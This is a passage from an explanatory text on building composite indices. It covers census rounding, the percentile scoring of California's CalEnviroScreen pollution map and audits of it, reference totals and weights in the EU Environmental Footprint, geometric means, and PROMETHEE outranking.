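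Epsilon can't be used to compare these methods. Suppose the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, and a village has either 14 or 15 residents over 85, depending on Alice's answer. The published figure is then 10 or 20, and anyone who knows about the other 14 learns her answer for certain. By definition, ε is infinite here, as it is for almost any rounding rule, careful or careless. The Bureau will need another measure of exposure to show that one table is safer than another.

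The committee that chose 19.61 has also changed. A new charter in July 2026 made a political appointee its co-chair and added others as members, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee*.

The government may also remove part of the exposure by not asking some questions. In September 2026 it proposed to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and to exclude most noncitizens from the count. Talking Points Memo obtained drafts of the final rules, which were close to publication in early December. The drafts defend dropping race and ethnicity partly as protection against government misuse of the data. Opponents reply that people would lose evidence they need to prove discrimination. The change would also make the 2021 accuracy target impossible to apply, since it was based on the share of the largest racial or ethnic group.

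None of this is final, since the Bureau plans to release trial data for public comment in mid-2027 and a new administration could revoke the ban on noise before the count begins in 2030.

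## Percentile scores in California's pollution map

California scores the pollution in each neighbourhood by comparing it with pollution elsewhere in the state. A place with more ozone than 87 per cent of neighbourhoods scores 87 for ozone, so the state doesn't have to put a price on ozone or ask a panel how bad it is. The scores appear on a map called CalEnviroScreen, which the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) publishes for the state's environmental agency, CalEPA.

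CalEPA uses the map to designate "disadvantaged communities", mainly the quarter of neighbourhoods with the highest scores. By law, at least 25 per cent of the state's revenue from auctioning greenhouse-gas allowances must go to them. CalMatters (2026) puts the total since 2015 at $7.2 billion or more.

### From 23 indicators to one score

The neighbourhoods are census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. OEHHA's *Update to the California Communities Environmental Health Screening Tool* (2026), the draft report on version 5.0 of the map, describes 23 indicators in four groups. Two of the groups make up a tract's "pollution burden", and the other two make up its "population characteristics", meaning how vulnerable its residents are.

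| Group | Indicators | Weight of each within its half |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, PM2.5, diesel particles, drinking water, lead risk in housing, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 1/12 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 1/18 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, heart attacks, diabetes, low birth weight | 1/8 |
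| Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing costs, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 1/10 |

OEHHA first gives each tract a percentile score on every indicator and averages the percentiles within each group. Call the four averages E, N, S and F, in the order of the table. The pollution burden is

P = (E + N/2) / 1.5.

Environmental effects count half as much as exposures because they record that pollutants are present, and not that people come into contact with them. The population score is the plain average, Q = (S + F)/2. OEHHA then divides P and Q by the highest values in the state, multiplies each by 10, and multiplies the two results together:

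score = (10P / highest P) × (10Q / highest Q).

The maximum is 100. Finally, OEHHA ranks all the tracts by this score and converts it into a percentile too.

Its worked example is tract 6019008501 in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

| Group | Highest percentile | Lowest percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Drinking water, 99.85 | Traffic, 11.58 | 63.42 |
| Environmental effects | Hazardous waste, 98.01 | Impaired waters, 0 | 44.29 |
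| Sensitive populations | Diabetes, 98.82 | Heart attacks, 66.19 | 88.16 |
| Socioeconomic factors | Linguistic isolation, 97.88 | Housing costs, 46.32 | 81.13 |

The tract's pollution burden is (63.42 + 22.15)/1.5 = 57.05, and its population score is 84.65. The highest values in the state are 82.12 and 96.10, so the two scores, scaled to a maximum of 10, are 6.95 and 8.81. Their product is 61.23, which puts the tract in the top 5 per cent.

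(A footnote to the example gives the second maximum as 95.2, which would make the score 61.8. The slip cannot affect any designation, because a different maximum changes every tract's score by the same proportion.)

### Why the two halves multiply

OEHHA multiplies because poverty and illness make pollution more harmful. It cites a study of postmenopausal women in which the link between particle pollution and cardiovascular disease was 50 per cent stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. A weighted sum cannot represent this kind of interaction, which was one of the objections to adding up the harms of drugs.

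Multiplying the two halves of the score also limits how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, as in the OECD's example of two countries. A tract therefore needs high scores on both to rank near the top.

However, multiplying the scores makes sense only if zero on each scale means no pollution or no vulnerability. Suppose tract X scores 8 for pollution and 2 for vulnerability, and tract Y scores 3 and 5. X's product is higher, 16 to 15. If the zero point of the vulnerability scale were one point higher, the tracts would score 1 and 4 for vulnerability, and Y's product would be higher, 12 to 8. OEHHA warns that a place at the 30th percentile isn't necessarily three times as affected as one at the 10th, yet its formula treats a vulnerability of 6 as twice a vulnerability of 3.

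### What a percentile does to a reading

In OEHHA's definition, a percentile is the percentage of places with lower values:

F̂(x) = 100 × (number of tracts with a reading below x) / (number of tracts).

Apart from the treatment of ties, this is what statisticians call the empirical distribution function. It approximates F, the function that gives the probability of a reading no higher than x. Putting a continuous variable X through its own distribution function is called the probability integral transform, and the result always has the same flat distribution between 0 and 1. For any u in that range,

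P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

A tenth of tracts score between 0 and 10, another tenth between 10 and 20, and so on, however the original readings were distributed. The table shows the consequences for ten invented tracts. Readings are in micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, and the last column gives the min-max score for comparison.

| Tract | Reading | Percentile | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
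| A | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9.0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| C | 9.1 | 20 | 5.0 |
| D | 9.2 | 30 | 5.5 |
| E | 9.3 | 40 | 5.9 |
| F | 9.4 | 50 | 6.4 |
| G | 9.5 | 60 | 6.8 |
| H | 10.0 | 70 | 9.1 |
| I | 12.0 | 80 | 18.2 |
| J | 30.0 | 90 | 100 |

Percentiles depend only on the order of the readings, so measuring in nanograms, or even taking logarithms, would not change them. The size of an outlier doesn't affect them either. If J's reading were 300 instead of 30, every percentile would stay the same, but I's min-max score would fall from 18.2 to 1.4.

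A drawback of percentile scores is that they also discard the size of differences. J's pollution is two and a half times I's, but J scores only 10 points higher, the same gap as between B and C. If J cut its pollution from 30 to 13, its score would stay at 90, but G could lower its score from 60 to 10 by cutting its pollution from 9.5 to 8.9.

In the first section, each extra native unit added w/(U − L) to the score everywhere on the scale. With percentiles, it adds w × f(x), where f(x) is the density of tracts around the reading x. An extra microgram therefore adds more where more tracts have similar readings. The score rises by 100 points per microgram between B and G, and by about half a point per microgram between I and J. This 180-fold difference comes only from the spacing of the tracts, although some research does suggest that each extra microgram is more dangerous where the air is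 cleaner.

If all ten tracts halved their pollution, every score would stay the same. The scores can still show which places are worst off, but they can't show whether California is getting cleaner. The *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis* by MTC/ABAG, the Bay Area's regional planners, applies the 75th-percentile cut-off separately within each version, so a quarter of the tracts will qualify however clean or dirty the state becomes.

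The flat distribution also affects the weights. If every tract had safe drinking water, with only tiny differences between tracts, the water percentiles would still run from 0 to nearly 100 and count at full weight.

OEHHA gives tracts where a hazard is absent a score of zero and leaves them out when it ranks the others. Parlier's score of 19.87 for cleanup sites therefore ranks it only among tracts that have such sites nearby. If half of California's tracts had none, counting them would raise Parlier's score to about 60.

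### Is there a good reason to use percentiles?

OEHHA's simplest reason for using percentiles is that people understand them. It also argues that percentiles suit data with many different distributions, and that preserving the size of differences would require more confidence in the measurements than OEHHA has.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. Percentiles limit how much one wildly wrong reading can affect other tracts' scores, but they magnify small errors in the middle of the ranking, where readings are close together. An error of 0.35 micrograms in D's reading would move D from the 30th percentile to the 60th, but by less than two points on the min-max scale.

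A better reason for using percentiles is that OEHHA wants to find places with many high readings, and it thinks a few extreme readings should not be enough. Using percentiles applies that judgement about harm, but it also means that Parlier would score the same for drinking water whether its contamination was slightly worse than the next-ranked tract's or ten times as bad.

OEHHA no longer uses percentiles to combine contaminants within the drinking-water indicator. Version 4.0 ranked tracts on each contaminant and added up the percentiles. Version 5.0 divides each contaminant's concentration by a benchmark, usually half the legal maximum, and adds up the ratios. With that benchmark, a contaminant at twice the legal maximum contributes 4, and one at a tenth of it contributes 0.2. The legal maximums serve as official reference points, and the size of a difference in concentration matters until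 OEHHA converts the finished index, together with a measure of violations, into percentiles.

### The audit by Huynh and colleagues

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, tested how much choices like these affect who gets the money. They varied the health measures, the scaling method and the method of combining scores in version 4.0, which had 8,035 tracts and 21 indicators. They tried z-scores, among other scaling methods, and added health measures from federal estimates of conditions such as cancer and chronic kidney disease.

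They found that 16.1 per cent of all tracts, about 1,300, could gain or lose a designation, compared with only about 2,000 tracts that had one. Switching from percentiles to z-scores changed the set of designated tracts by 5.3 per cent.

The 16 per cent is the share of tracts that move under at least one of the alternative models, so any single alternative may move fewer. Testing more models can raise this share but not lower it, which is why Huynh and colleagues call it a likely underestimate. Some of the movement comes from changing what the map measures, since a map that includes cancer describes a different kind of vulnerability. Replacing percentiles with z-scores tests the effect of percentiles more directly, and that effect is much smaller.

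The uncertainty is greatest at the cut-off, the 75th percentile, where it can change whether a tract qualifies. A tract there could vary by 44 percentile ranks between models. At the 95th percentile the range was 18, so a tract like Parlier's would probably qualify under any model. In its draft report, OEHHA likewise considers the results most useful for identifying communities with high scores. CalEPA, however, has to use them to distinguish tracts at the 74th percentile from tracts at the 76th.

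*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that designation raised a tract's funding by 104 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 62 to 145 per cent). The increase came to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each. The estimate uses funding from 2017 to 2021 and version 3.0 scores, because too few projects had yet received money under version 4.0.

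### Who gains from a different model?

Huynh and colleagues also built an alternative map that included more health conditions and no longer penalised tracts for extreme readings. It designated more tracts with many people of colour living in poverty, but fewer tracts with many people of colour overall.

One cause is that the map averages its health indicators, so adding one reduces the weight on the others. Version 4.0 had only three, including low birth weight, which is especially common among Black infants. Cancer also affects Black Californians disproportionately, but less so. Adding it would cause tracts with large Black populations to lose designations. A list of health indicators that seems fairer and more complete can therefore take money away from a group harmed by all of them.

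The existing asthma indicator can understate illness among immigrants because it counts visits to emergency departments, which some groups use less than others. Replacing it with survey data on chronic lung disease led to the designation of more tracts where at least 30 per cent of residents were born abroad.

To see how far someone could exploit this freedom, Huynh and colleagues used a computer to search for the combination of methods, health measures and weights that most favoured one political party. These choices could tilt the map towards a party by up to 39 per cent, or against it by up to 34 per cent. These figures are upper limits, and the researchers do not suggest that anyone has done this. An official who proposed such weights would have to defend them in public, but a smaller tilt made up of individually reasonable choices would be harder to detect.

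In its draft report on version 5.0, OEHHA accepts that its simple methods make the map sensitive to the choice of indicators and how they are combined. The agency mentions the fear of political manipulation, but says public input, openness and reproducible methods prevent misuse. Openness made the audit possible, and Huynh and colleagues praise the agency for it. But openness doesn't help residents of a tract that misses the cut-off by one point, who see a single score with no range.

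OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* rejects requests for new weights in this version, on the grounds that major changes to the model need longer research. The agency plans to revisit the weights when it evaluates climate data for version 6.0, starting in 2027. It also concedes that the map is not meant to settle every funding decision.

Huynh went further, telling CalMatters that composite indicators are "really just meant to be exploratory tools". That is hard to reconcile with the law, which requires CalEPA to identify communities using geographic, socioeconomic, health and environmental criteria, so it has to combine such data somehow. The audit's suggestions are more practical. They include accepting a tract that qualifies under any of several models, tiered funding, and lotteries weighted by score. Adding one alternative model would increase the number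 of designated tracts by 10 per cent and, by the audit's measure, halve the sensitivity.

### Version 5.0 changes everything at once

The map has changed repeatedly since its first edition. *Nation-Leading CalEnviroScreen Marks a Decade of Prioritizing Vulnerable Communities* (California Governor's Office, 2023) lists new indicators for water, lead and housing costs, and a move from ZIP codes to census tracts, which are smaller. Each version is an anchor version, as defined in the first section, but uses a whole distribution of readings instead of two anchors. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of similar maps, reports that the archived versions let users trace how the method has changed.

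Version 5.0 came out on 1 July 2026 with newer data for most indicators and the tract boundaries of the 2020 census. It also added two indicators, one for diabetes and one for small sources of toxic air pollution such as petrol stations and oil wells. The number of tracts rose from 8,035 to 9,106.

About 80 per cent of the tracts in the top quarter stayed the same, according to CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026). An official gave the same figure for the January draft in KPBS's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* (2026). The top quarter now has 2,259 tracts, so roughly 450 must be new to it. Only 183 tracts, about 2 per cent of the state's tracts, rose or fell by more than 30 percentile points.

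OEHHA says it is hard to pinpoint why a score has changed. The new indicators are the easiest cause to isolate, because anyone can recalculate a score without them. Without them, and with the same statewide maximums, Parlier's score would be 58.6 instead of 61.2. Adding them also reduced the weight of the older indicators in their groups. With diabetes included, each of the other three health indicators makes up an eighth of the population score, down from a sixth. The audit warned of this dilution, although its effect on Black neighbourhoods depends on how closely diabetes correlates with low birth weight across the state.

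Of the 183 tracts with big changes, 38 had been in the top quarter under version 4.0, and OEHHA attributes most of their decreases to new tract boundaries. The Census Bureau had often split a large tract into smaller ones, so several different scores replaced a single average.

New data are harder to interpret because the method of measurement often changed too. For diesel emissions from road traffic, version 4.0 used a typical July week in 2016, and version 5.0 uses every day of 2021. A lower reading could reflect cleaner lorries or just the change in seasons covered. OEHHA could isolate some of these effects by changing one input at a time and recording each tract's score after every step. The results would depend partly on the order of the steps, because the two halves of the score are multiplied together. A tract's score can also rise or fall because of changes in other tracts.

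Several factors affected the score of the Hunters Point tract in San Francisco, which is next to a contaminated former naval shipyard. The tract's boundary stayed the same, but its population doubled. OEHHA thinks wealthier people moved into new housing there, which lowered the tract's vulnerability without improving anything for its longer-term residents. Local objections led the agency to discover two mistakes in the draft. It had omitted diesel emissions from some sources, including construction equipment, and a wrong address had placed a large producer of hazardous waste outside the tract. OEHHA corrected both and added a warning to the map for tracts with sharp changes.

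### How communities that lost their place were treated

Corrections can also move a neighbourhood out of the top quarter. CalMatters reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version. State officials say that more recent data and corrections changed scores only slightly, but a slight change is enough to move a tract that is near the cut-off. Because the scale is relative, a tract may drop out when missing emissions are added to the data for another city.

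CalEPA proposes to let tracts keep a designation they received under version 4.0, whatever they score now. Because tract boundaries have changed, a current tract qualifies if at least 25 per cent of it overlaps with a previously designated tract. Any threshold from 15 to 50 per cent gives almost the same result.

| Reason for designation in the 2026 proposal | Tracts |
|---|---|
| Top quarter of overall scores | 2,259 |
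| Top 5 per cent for pollution, with too little population data for an overall score | 9 |
| Designated under version 4.0 and no longer in the top quarter | 436 |
| Total | 2,704 |

Land under the control of federally recognised tribes also qualifies, because the state lacks much of the data it would need to score it.

In 2022, CalEPA let tracts keep the status they had held since 2017, but this protection lasts for only one revision, so tracts that kept their status only because of it don't get it again. Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, wants the state to restore tracts from the top quarter of version 3.0 and to extend the general cut-off to the top 35 per cent.

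Keeping old designations also makes the system less sensitive to the choice of model. Huynh and colleagues calculated that accepting tracts that qualified under either of two successive versions reduced this sensitivity by 40.7 per cent. But the rule doesn't help a tract that narrowly missed the cut-off in both versions, even though its true position may be just as uncertain.

The 436 extra tracts share the same guaranteed minimum with the other 2,268. They raise the number of tracts by 19 per cent, so the average share falls by about 16 per cent. CalEPA cites this kind of dilution as a reason not to raise the cut-off above 25 per cent. Public comments closed on 14 August, and in early September CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026) still described the designation as preliminary.

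## Reference totals in environmental footprints of products

Life cycle assessment estimates the environmental harm a product causes, from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal. For a cotton shirt, that includes harm from the insecticide sprayed on the field, the electricity used in the mill, years of washing and the final incineration. The results come in kilograms of carbon dioxide, cubic metres of water and many other units. To add them up, analysts often divide each one by a *reference total*, such as the world's annual total for that kind of harm, and then apply weights. Unlike California's percentiles, this method preserves the size of the differences between products, but a product's score still depends on what everyone else emits.

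The European Commission recommends one version of this method, the Environmental Footprint, which covers 16 kinds of harm, or impact categories. *Updated characterisation and normalisation factors for the Environmental Footprint 3.1 method* (Andreasi Bassi, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2023) describes the edition released in July 2022, which the Commission still listed as the reference package in August 2026.

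### From emissions to a single score

The calculation has four steps.

1. List everything the product emits or uses up over its life.
2. Convert the items in each category to a common unit. A kilogram of fossil methane, for example, counts as 29.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
3. Divide each category's result by its reference total.
4. Multiply by the category's weight and add.

If I is the product's impact in a category, R the reference total and w the weight, the score is

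S = w₁I₁/R₁ + w₂I₂/R₂ + … + wₙIₙ/Rₙ,

and a higher score is worse. In the terms of the first section, each value function is a straight line with anchors at zero and R, and the price of a native unit is w/R.

The Joint Research Centre's *Global normalisation factors for the Environmental Footprint and Life Cycle Assessment* provides totals for all 16 categories. It applies the second step to the whole world by multiplying total emissions of each substance in 2010 by that substance's conversion factor and adding the results. Dividing a total by the population of 6.9 billion gives a figure per person.

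| Category | World total per person per year, EF 3.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 7,550 kg of CO₂ equivalent | 21.06% |
| Particulate matter | 0.000595 cases of disease | 8.96% |
| Water use | 11,500 m³, adjusted for scarcity | 8.51% |
| Fossil resources | 65,000 MJ | 8.32% |
| Minerals and metals | 0.0636 kg of antimony equivalent | 7.55% |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | 56,700 toxic units | about 2% |

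The first five weights appear in *Environmental impact categories*, an online table. The last comes from the European Commission's *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025), a working document for its technical advisers. The Joint Research Centre (2018) recommended the weights after ranking the categories by their relevance to environmental problems overall and adjusting for the robustness of the results. The robustness factor is 0.87 for climate change but only 0.17 for toxicity, because the data and models for toxic substances received the lowest grade on every test.

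Without the robustness factors, climate change would count about twice as much as ecotoxicity instead of ten times as much. The factors make a harm count for less when researchers know less about it, which is a milder form of what EPA did to air pollution. When the Commission consulted its advisers in 2025, eight wanted to keep the factors and two wanted to remove them.

### Two shirts

An invented cotton shirt causes 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, 6 cubic metres of water use and 300 units of ecotoxicity. An invented polyester shirt causes 8 kilograms, 1 cubic metre and 110 units. The two shirts are equal in the other 13 categories. The table gives their scores in millionths, first with the reference totals of the previous edition, EF 3.0, and then with the current ones. The old totals were 8,100 kilograms for climate change and 42,700 units for ecotoxicity. The total for water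 has not changed.

| | Cotton, EF 3.0 | Polyester, EF 3.0 | Cotton, EF 3.1 | Polyester, EF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 104.0 | 208.0 | 111.6 | 223.2 |
| Water use | 44.4 | 7.4 | 44.4 | 7.4 |
| Ecotoxicity | 140.5 | 51.5 | 105.8 | 38.8 |
| Total | 288.9 | **266.9** | **261.8** | 269.4 |

Polyester is better with the old totals and cotton with the new ones, although neither shirt's impacts have changed. In a real update they probably would change, because EF 3.1 revised some of the conversion factors used for both products and the world totals. The robustness factor matters even more. Without it, ecotoxicity would count about five times as much relative to climate change, and polyester would be better by a wide margin with either set of totals.

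### The larger the total, the smaller the harm looks

Ecotoxicity counts for less in the new edition because its reference total rose by a third. Life cycle analysts call this effect inverse proportionality. If the world doubled its toxic emissions, the reference total would double and every shirt's ecotoxicity score would halve, even though each gram of insecticide would do at least as much damage as before.

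Whether this is a mistake depends on why the total changed. The weight for ecotoxicity is best understood as a swing weight, which compares all of the world's ecotoxicity with all of its climate impact, and likewise with the other categories. If the world's toxic emissions double, the total harm is twice as serious, so the weight should double too. But if researchers discover that they had undercounted the units, the same total harm is spread over more units, so each unit should count for less and the weight should stay the same.

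The revisions in EF 3.1 reflected better measurement, since the reference year remained 2010. Researchers changed the conversion factors for some substances and corrected errors in the data. The Commission plans to use newer emissions data in the next edition, EF 4.0, so changes in the totals will reflect both real changes in the world and better measurement. It intends to recalibrate the weights to make room for two new categories, microplastics and biodiversity, but it has put off a full review. It also proposes to take some of the weight for microplastics from toxicity, which would reduce the influence of toxicity, much as new health indicators reduce the influence of the old ones in California's map.

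The reference total for non-cancer human toxicity fell by 44 per cent, mainly because researchers decided that carbon monoxide should no longer count. The same amount of any other poison therefore scores 78 per cent higher than before. Andreasi Bassi and colleagues tested 49 representative products under both editions. This category was among the five largest contributors for 5 of them under the old edition and 12 under the new one. For cheese, it rose from fifth to second, and the overall score rose by 4.6 per cent even though the climate impact fell by 12 per cent.

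Such changes are usually modest. In the paper's table, 24 of the 49 products changed by less than 2 per cent, though the text gives the number as 40. Wine had the largest fall, 15 per cent, and animal feed the largest rise, 13 per cent. In a larger test of 2,752 datasets on materials, energy and waste treatment, the category that contributed most to the score changed in 6 per cent of cases.

### Emissions missing from the total

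The reference total is an estimate, and if it is too low, it inflates the scores in its category. If the true world total for ecotoxicity were twice the published figure, using the true total would halve both shirts' ecotoxicity scores, and cotton would lead by 41 points instead of 8.

*Normalisation and weighting in life cycle assessment* (Pizzol, Laurent and colleagues, 2017) explains why this problem mainly affects toxicity. Climate change and acidification come from a small number of substances that governments monitor well. Toxic substances are far more numerous, and inventories of world emissions leave out many of them. A product's inventory is often more complete, because its analysts know what the factory and the farm use. If a pesticide appears only in the product's inventory, the analyst divides a toxicity figure that includes it by a world total that doesn't.

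A 2023 comparison of five sets of reference totals gives an extreme example. One set used economic statistics covering 78 substances, and its ecotoxicity total was about a hundredth of the total in another set, which used product data covering 1,402. When the researchers applied the first set to a tomato, a shampoo, a television screen, a car and a house, ecotoxicity came out as the largest harm for every product.

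The Commission's totals are more complete, but they rely heavily on European statistics. Where researchers have only European figures, they use GDP to scale them up to the world. This probably understates the total for any pesticide that Europe has restricted but other regions still spray.

The size of an error in one substance's figure is a poor guide to the error in the total. The propane figure in the world inventory behind EF 3.0 was a million times too low, but correcting it raised the total for smog formation by only 0.6 per cent, because propane contributes so little to smog.

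### The same harms for solar panels and paper

In *Normalization in Comparative Life Cycle Assessment to Support Environmental Decision Making*, Cucurachi, Seager and Prado (2017) argue that even perfect reference totals would not make the method suitable for choosing between products. A total shows how large a product's impact is compared with the world's, but a buyer needs to know where the options differ. If two shirts are equally toxic, toxicity should not affect the choice between them, however toxic they are.

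In a study also published in 2017, Prado's team tested whether reference totals highlight the same categories whatever the product. They applied three established methods to each of four unrelated comparisons, of solar panels, electricity supplies, types of concrete and paper pulp. Together, the methods had five sets of reference totals for Europe, the United States or the world. The team divided the impacts by the totals, weighted every category equally and calculated each category's average share of the score.

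| Method | Reference totals | Categories with the largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| CML (Dutch) | Europe, world | Marine ecotoxicity |
| ReCiPe (Dutch) | Europe, world | Freshwater ecotoxicity, marine ecotoxicity, human toxicity |
| TRACI (American) | United States | Cancer, other human toxicity, ecotoxicity |

Each method picked out the same categories in all four comparisons. With CML, marine ecotoxicity alone effectively determined which solar panel, concrete or pulp was best. An earlier analysis of 800 industrial processes found the same bias with CML and TRACI.

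Two further results make it unlikely that these categories dominate because they really are the worst harm in every case. First, nearly all of them were forms of toxicity, where the reference totals are known to have gaps. Second, Prado's team measured how far the options differed, allowing for uncertainty in the data. Under ReCiPe, the solar panels differed most in water depletion and were almost indistinguishable in freshwater and marine ecotoxicity. A buyer who followed the total would have chosen a panel largely on the harms for which the data showed hardly any difference.

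The test did not include the Environmental Footprint or its weights, under which the pattern is weaker. In EF 3.1, climate change contributes most to the score of 32 of the 49 representative products, ecotoxicity to 9, and minerals and metals to 8. Climate change leads so often partly because it has more than twice the weight of any other category. The Commission chose that weight openly, whereas nobody chose to make marine ecotoxicity decisive. The low weight on toxicity also offsets some of the inflation from incomplete totals, but only crudely, because the size of the gap in the totals varies by substance.

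For choosing between products, Cucurachi and colleagues prefer outranking, which compares the options in pairs.

### What companies may claim in public

ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment, makes both reference totals and weights optional. It forbids weighting in studies meant to support a public claim that one product is better for the environment than a competing one. Under the standard, the makers of the cotton shirt could publish its results next to the polyester shirt's in all 16 categories, but they could not advertise that cotton has the lower weighted score, 262 to 269.

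The standard's reason is that weights rest on value choices and have no scientific basis. There were also commercial and legal concerns, since a company could easily find weights that favour its own product, as the two shirts show.

Pizzol and colleagues call this verdict one-sided, because every stage of life cycle assessment involves value choices. Analysts decide which products to compare, which harms to include and how many years of warming to count. The ban also fails to keep weights out. An analyst who divides the results by reference totals and adds them up has given every category a weight of one, which readers may mistake for neutrality. The ban does protect readers from an unexplained single number, but requiring companies to publish the category results and several sets of weights would do the same without hiding the trade-offs between harms.

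Practitioners seem to share these doubts but use the scores anyway. Pizzol and colleagues surveyed 216 people through mailing lists and online groups. The respondents considered reference totals and weights relevant to decisions but rated their robustness poorly. People who calculated weighted scores more often also tended to use them more often to communicate results, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between how often they calculated the scores and any rating of scientific quality was no more than 0.58.

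### Current emissions or planetary limits?

With a total based on current emissions, a product's harm is compared with what the average person causes today, without any judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If the world emits five times too much carbon dioxide but uses only half the water it safely could, the product is still compared with the current total for each, and only the weights can reflect that carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem.

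The alternative is to divide by a limit, L, that the planet can tolerate, shared equally among its people. The result is the fraction of a person's allowance that the product uses up. Since

I/L = (I/R) × (R/L),

this is the same as using current totals and multiplying each weight by R/L, the degree to which the world exceeds the limit. Suppose the limits are a fifth of current emissions for carbon dioxide, twice current use for water and equal to the current total for ecotoxicity. These are invented figures. The cotton shirt then scores 686 and the polyester one 1,158, so cotton's narrow lead becomes a very large one.

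Planetary limits solve two of the problems above. Growth in the world's emissions no longer makes a product look better, and gaps in the emissions inventory cannot distort limits set independently of it. (The 2023 comparison derived its land-use limit from the current total, so that limit is not independent.) In the same comparison, dividing by limits gave climate change and particulate matter large shares for most of the 144 products tested. The world has already passed the limits for both harms, so there is at least a reason for them to dominate.

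But using limits means assuming that an impact is tolerable up to L and that everyone should have the same allowance, wherever they live. An equal allowance makes some sense for carbon dioxide, which mixes throughout the atmosphere, but much less for water, which may be scarce in one valley and plentiful in the next. Scientists also dispute whether the proposed limits reflect real ecological thresholds. Combining the limits with the existing weights may count urgency twice, since the people who ranked climate change first probably did so partly because the world emits too much.

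A weighted sum doesn't enforce the limits either. The last kilogram below the limit adds as much to the sum as the first one above it, and a product that uses a large share of the climate allowance can make up for it by using little water.

The European Commission's advisers discussed planetary limits for EF 4.0 in 2025. Seven preferred to update the current sources, and six preferred to move towards a global inventory developed under the United Nations. The Commission chose to update the current sources and left planetary limits for later.

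### An order that does not depend on units

Another way to avoid the faults of reference totals is to use a formula in which they cannot affect the order. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an index meaningful if the order it gives doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, showed which indices pass this test when every harm is on a ratio scale and analysts choose each unit independently. Only the weighted geometric mean does,

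G = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × Iₙ^wₙ,

with weights that sum to 1.

We can see why by taking logarithms. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies every product's reading by 1,000, which adds the same constant to the logarithm of each. If the order of the products stays the same when any constant is added to all their logarithms for any harm, and the order has no sudden jumps, it must come from a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is the logarithm of G.

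Take the shirts' climate impact and ecotoxicity, with equal weights and no reference totals.

| | Cotton | Polyester |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, CO₂ in kilograms | 152 | **59** |
| Plain average, CO₂ in grams | **2,150** | 4,055 |
| Geometric mean, CO₂ in kilograms | 34.6 | **29.7** |
| Geometric mean, CO₂ in grams | 1,095 | **938** |

The ranking by plain average reverses when the unit changes, but the geometric mean is lower for polyester in both units. Dividing by a reference total is another change of unit, so it can't alter the geometric mean's ranking either. With the Environmental Footprint's weights on all 16 categories, the geometric mean is about 2.7 per cent higher for cotton than for polyester under both EF 3.0 and EF 3.1, and would still be if a reference total were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

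The theorem does not prove that the Commission's weighted sum is meaningless, because each reference total is in the same unit as the impact it divides. Switching to grams changes both and does not change the score. The weighted sum passes the test because it uses outside information about how much of one harm to trade for another, and its weakness is the quality of that information.

With a geometric mean, a product that has no impact in one category scores zero overall, so a shirt that used no water would get the best possible score however much carbon dioxide it caused. Negative impacts are a worse problem because the formula breaks down below zero. They can arise when analysts credit waste incineration with the power-station emissions it avoids, as they often do.

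Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list the geometric mean's penalty for uneven results as an advantage in indices where higher is better, such as the Human Development Index. For harms, lower is better, so the geometric mean favours uneven results. If the scores in the OECD's example from the first section (21, 1, 1 and 1 against four scores of 6) were harms, the option with one very severe harm would look almost three times better than the balanced one.

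Trade-offs also become proportional. Halving a shirt's climate impact from 8 kilograms to 4 improves its score by the same factor as halving a car's from 8 tonnes to 4, and each would offset the same percentage increase in water use. This suits product footprints badly, because a kilogram of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a shirt or a car, though it can suit an index of a country's overall condition.

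## Outranking applied to five solar technologies

Outranking compares options two at a time. One option outranks another if there is enough support for calling it at least as good, and no strong enough objection. For each harm, the analyst subtracts one option's measurement from the other's in the harm's own unit and judges whether the difference is large enough to matter, so the comparison requires no price, percentile or estimate of the world's emissions.

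Bernard Roy, a French decision analyst, and his colleagues developed the first outranking method, ELECTRE, in the mid-1960s. Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE, which is easier to follow, in 1982. Each name now covers a family of methods.

### Net flows in PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE gives each harm two thresholds. The indifference threshold, q, is the largest difference that the analyst considers negligible, and the preference threshold, p, is the smallest that counts in full. If one option is better than another by d, its preference score on that harm is

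- 0, if d ≤ q
- (d − q) / (p − q), if q < d < p
- 1, if d ≥ p.

Multiplying these scores by the weights and adding them gives π(a, b), the strength of the preference for a over b. An option's net flow is everything it wins minus everything it loses:

φ(a) = sum of [π(a, b) − π(b, a)] over every other option b.

PROMETHEE II, the version that gives a complete ranking, orders the options from the highest net flow (best) to the lowest.

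Take routes A and B for the delivery robot in the first section, with equal weights and invented thresholds.

| Harm | q | p | Better route | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 2 | 10 | A, by 10 | 1 |
| kWh | 0.1 | 0.5 | B, by 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Injuries per million trips | 1 | 3 | B, by 4 | 1 |
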